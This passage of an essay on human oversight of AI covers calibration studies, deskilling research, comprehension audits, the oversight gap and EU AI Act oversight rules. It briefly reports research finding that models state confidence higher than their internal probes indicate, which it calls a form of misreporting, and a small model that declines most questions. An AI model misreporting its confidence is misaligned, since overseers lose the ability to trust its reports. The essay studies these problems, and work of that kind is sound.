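| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 56 | 49 |

Some of the models' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key, which marked correct answers wrong. The reviewers couldn't settle 689 of the questions, so the remaining calibration errors may also be somewhat overstated. They are still large, though, and Gemini 3 Pro had the worst calibration in the table despite having the highest accuracy.

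Newer models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

The most demanding test used open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were unclear, flawed or already solved. The model's average estimate of its chance of settling each of the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine, and its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351.

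The design probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that picks the problems where its confidence is highest will tend to pick those where its confidence is too high. The model was also predicting whether it could find a proof, which is different from judging how far the manager should trust an answer she already has.

Its forecasts were still useful for ranking problems. When a problem it solved was paired with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) that it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). If System A's confidence were equally informative, the manager could send its least confident answers to the engineer first, even if she didn't rely on the exact percentages.

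But she would have to test the ranking on her own kind of question. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) finds that a language model's calibration was close to random on specialist medical questions, and that five methods of correcting it failed. The model's confidence seemed to reflect its familiarity with the general subject, which had little to do with whether it could do the specialist reasoning. Good results on easier medical questions would have hidden this problem.

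Some models seem to have better information about their own reliability than they report. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that probes on two models' activations accurately estimated the probability that an answer was right, while the models' stated confidence was systematically too high. This gap is a form of misreporting, though it needn't involve intent to deceive. Developers could try to narrow it by training models to state the probe's estimate.

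A system can also avoid false answers by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In September 2026, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, 1%. It had probably declined to answer most of the questions it didn't know. The manager could trust such a system not to invent a snow load, but it might decline every time she asked for one.

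### Honest and wrong

Suppose System A passes every test of honesty. It gives the same answer whoever asks, probes find no sign of a lie, and it has no deception to confess. It reports 97% confidence that the strengthened roof will hold, and 97% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

The roof could still be one of the other 3%. If none of the drawings or photographs shows the duct, System A will sincerely report that every truss is intact. Unlike the system in the vault example, which had worked out that the diamond was gone but might not report it, System A has no hidden knowledge to elicit. It won't learn about the duct unless somebody looks in the roof space and tells it.

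## Keeping and building the human knowledge an audit needs

Whenever the manager could not check something herself, she has turned to a structural engineer. He marks the random samples, reviews System A's assumptions and settles its disagreements with System B. He can do this because he spent years doing roof calculations himself. If AI systems take over those calculations, he will get less practice, and the junior engineers who would have replaced him may never get enough.

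### Bainbridge's dilemma

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among supervisors of automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of a job and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because the situation is usually abnormal, but people who mostly watch lose that skill. The first supervisors of an automated plant can still cope because they learned to do the job by hand, but their successors never had that practice.

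More reliable systems make this worse, since their supervisors take over less often. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly on each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. But simulators can't prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen.

The manager would find it hard to notice the engineer's skill fading. Suppose the engineer used to catch 80% of System A's mistakes and now catches 64%. If he reports no mistakes in 300 answers, the highest plausible error rate is now about 1.6% instead of 1.25%, but she receives the same report. When a sample does contain mistakes, he will report fewer of them than before, and she may conclude that System A has improved.

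### Endoscopists working without AI again

The most direct evidence of lost skill in working experts comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

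Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

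The fall is probably too large to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but the AI system may not have caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers didn't assign doctors or periods at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

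Trainees may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than the training. The introduction to a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, still says that evidence is scarce on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skills.

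The manager could reasonably treat the Polish result as a warning. To check for the same effect, she could repeat the test with planted mistakes every year and see whether her engineer's catch rate falls.

### Learning a programming library with AI

A worker can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete, correct solutions, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

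The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an auditor most needs. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped the programmers learn. The AI group wasn't clearly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group didn't.

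The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
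| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group without AI averaged 67%, so people who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well as those without it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more to begin with.

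Critics have mostly objected to broad readings of the result. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the study proves, as some readers had concluded, that AI makes people slower and dumber. InfoQ (2026) reports the objection that the study measured how people learn an unfamiliar library rather than how AI affects programmers in general. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure what participants remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that real skills take months or years to develop, and that their participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. They expect AI agents, which require less human involvement than a chat assistant, to harm learning more.

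Later studies mostly found similar results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. People who were struggling may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't show that the help caused all of the difference.

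*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online records to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Programmers who use AI to practise more effectively and those who use it to avoid practising can produce equally good AI-assisted work. The patterns suggest that qualifying for these contests separates the two groups. This gives a manager a reason to prefer an engineer who has passed a supervised exam without AI over one with an impressive portfolio.

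None of this shows how much skill whole professions are losing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

### What the original authors caught

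In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues give an example of what expert knowledge can still add. They gave research questions from two unpublished AI papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out similarly.

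A reviewer who checked only whether the agents could write and run the experiments might have accepted the work. The original authors had already spent a long time on the research question, so they could also judge whether the work answered it. Few clients will have a reviewer that well prepared, so the result is better evidence of what the best available experts can catch than of what ordinary review would catch.

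Two cases can't show how often agents fail at research or how often experts notice. The authors might also have preferred their own approach to a different but acceptable one. Still, automating the engineering did not remove the need for someone who understood the question. If researchers stop doing such projects themselves, fewer people will be able to judge such work.

### How much does an overseer need to understand?

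Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *cognitive integrity threshold*, the minimum a person in a given role must understand to oversee an AI system's work. A person below it can still approve the work but can't tell when to reject it. The threshold has three parts, and they argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. They also suggest ways to test people without AI help, including the medical tests in the table.

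| Capacity | Test for a doctor | Possible test for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: finding faults in an answer | Review a patient's chart containing planted errors | Find a wrong snow load in an analysis |
| Reconstruction: rebuilding the reasoning | List the possible diagnoses unaided | Explain how the weight of the snow reaches the walls |
| Boundary awareness: knowing when to stop | Decide when to refer a case with missing evidence | Refuse to sign without a recent survey |

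The manager would fail the first two tests, but she could learn enough to pass a version of the third, for example by refusing any analysis based on drawings that predate the building's last alterations. The district could then meet the threshold as a team, with the engineer responsible for the structure and the manager for the building's history.

Lin and colleagues think that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding drops too low, because routine work continues normally until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they wrote a position paper and haven't measured a threshold in any profession. If people instead lose understanding gradually, any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary, but it could still be useful, as in a driving test.

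They also warn that such checks can become box-ticking when employers reward speed. If nobody in a role can meet the threshold, they recommend redesigning the work, narrowing the role or giving the responsibility to someone else, so that nobody is kept in the role only to take the blame.

Even people who understand the work may not have time to oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. The paper develops the idea for AI companies that use AI to do their research, but the district could have the same problem. If the district used to commission 10 structural analyses a year and the engineer could review 20, it had no gap. If System A produces 200 a year and each needs a full review, the gap is 180, even though the engineer is as skilled as before.

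Automation can also narrow the gap. A more accurate system needs less checking, its logs can make its work easier to inspect, and automating routine work can free people to review the rest. But people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, and companies may use the time they save to produce more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the developers of AI agents worsen the problem by measuring success mainly through speed, accuracy and throughput. The user has to pursue a goal with the agent while judging its steps, granting permissions and foreseeing consequences.

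One way to preserve understanding is to change how people work with the system. Lin and colleagues suggest having users state their assumptions before they see an answer and occasionally work through a problem unaided. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to AI assistants. An employer would still need a way to check whether people had kept the knowledge they needed.

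### Examining the people responsible

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing this directly. A *comprehension audit* is an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible understand work that AI did for them. They propose these audits for leading AI companies, where AI already writes most new code. The auditors would preferably be outsiders who work inside the company for months, with access to its code and documents.

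They would choose a *contribution*, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. Some choices would be random, to measure how well people across the company understand their work. Others would target important work or signs of trouble, such as a large change that nobody had commented on. If people failed to understand a tenth of contributions, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

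The auditors prepare before telling the team about the audit, then schedule the meeting soon enough that team members can't learn the material from scratch. They spend up to about 90 minutes asking what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors want to know what team members understood when they approved the work, so members have to say if they learned something afterwards.

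This supervision seems necessary. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings.

Each important part needs somebody on the team who can answer for it, but no one person has to know everything. The required depth of knowledge varies.

| Depth required | What it covers | Equivalent for the roof |
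|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its decisions | Why the method suits this roof, and what it assumes about steel and snow |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Which trusses are weakest, and by how much |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | Why System A's network produced this answer |

The limited tier is a sensible concession. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model works internally, so every team would fail a stricter standard.

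A team passes if its understanding is adequate throughout. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gaps are in less important areas or arose because a key person recently left. It fails if it has a single critical gap. The contributors must then stop developing the work, and the company must pause the release, including internal release, of anything that depends on it until the auditors verify that the team understands the work. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

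The pause gives managers a reason to leave people time to understand their work. Failing a team also narrows the oversight gap, because the team has to learn more and produces less in the meantime. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a failure, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff. A company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to weaken the standard or choose lenient auditors, so Bodkin and colleagues want governments to eventually mandate the audits.

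### Would comprehension audits work?

Nobody has yet tried this kind of audit, which examines whether a company's teams understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits. It would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting initial training and access arrangements. The auditors would grade separately at first and would need to agree at least 90% of the time. Comparing their grades would show whether the grading is consistent, but if every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether the teams understood their work or the exam was too easy.

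Their own data support the claim that human attention is becoming scarcer. They examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations between early 2024 and mid-2026. By the end, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on changes with detectable AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By a rough calculation, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

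Having fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean less understanding, since AI may write longer code for the same job or make fewer small mistakes to comment on. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80%. The projects also differ from the private work inside AI companies that the audits are meant for.

Even a well-run comprehension audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether the work is correct. Under the grading rules for findings and analysis, errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of comprehension. In one of the paper's two fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and passes because it can explain the system, including the part it put off. An engineer could likewise explain every step of System A's analysis, including its reliance on the 1974 drawings, and pass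 without knowing about the duct. Another engineer who couldn't explain the analysis might fail even if it was correct.

Understanding still makes mistakes easier to find, so a pass should raise the manager's confidence somewhat. But she would have to hire a second engineer to question the first, and would again depend on someone's judgment about who is qualified.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include those used for certain decisions about jobs, education, credit and policing, and some safety components of regulated products. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this requirement as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

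Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

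Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even if the manager's district were in the EU, a general-purpose system that analysed a gymnasium roof would probably not count as high-risk.

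Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer must understand. A person who can describe a system's known weaknesses and press the stop button may still be unable to tell that a particular answer is wrong. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A threshold like Lin and colleagues' could help regulators define competence, and an oral exam could test for it, but Article 14 requires neither.

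### Teaching experts what a system knows

Experts may also be able to learn from AI systems that have surpassed them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

The researchers looked for ideas in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers inside its network. They took positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another and recorded the activations for the better line, *z*⁺, and the worse one, *z*⁻. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the better line at least as high a score in every pair:

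*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻.

Many lists of weights might satisfy this, so they chose the list whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. The result is a candidate concept, a pattern that AlphaZero seems to favour.

They kept only candidate concepts that were new and could be taught. A concept counted as new if it fitted activations from AlphaZero's own games better than activations from human games. To test whether it could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating it and checked whether that version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

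Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new set, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

This is encouraging, because these players had very little left to learn from other people. But there were only four of them, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The study also measured how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they later won more games. The filter for teachable ideas probably removed some of the concepts people would find hardest to understand.

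Copying AlphaZero is fairly safe because its results show that it plays better than people. We can be much less sure that System A outperforms people on unusual roofs. If its method for drifting snow were wrong and the engineer learned it, he would start making the same mistake and stop catching it. Before using the method to check System A's work, he should test it against independent evidence, such as measurements from roofs that have been through heavy snow.
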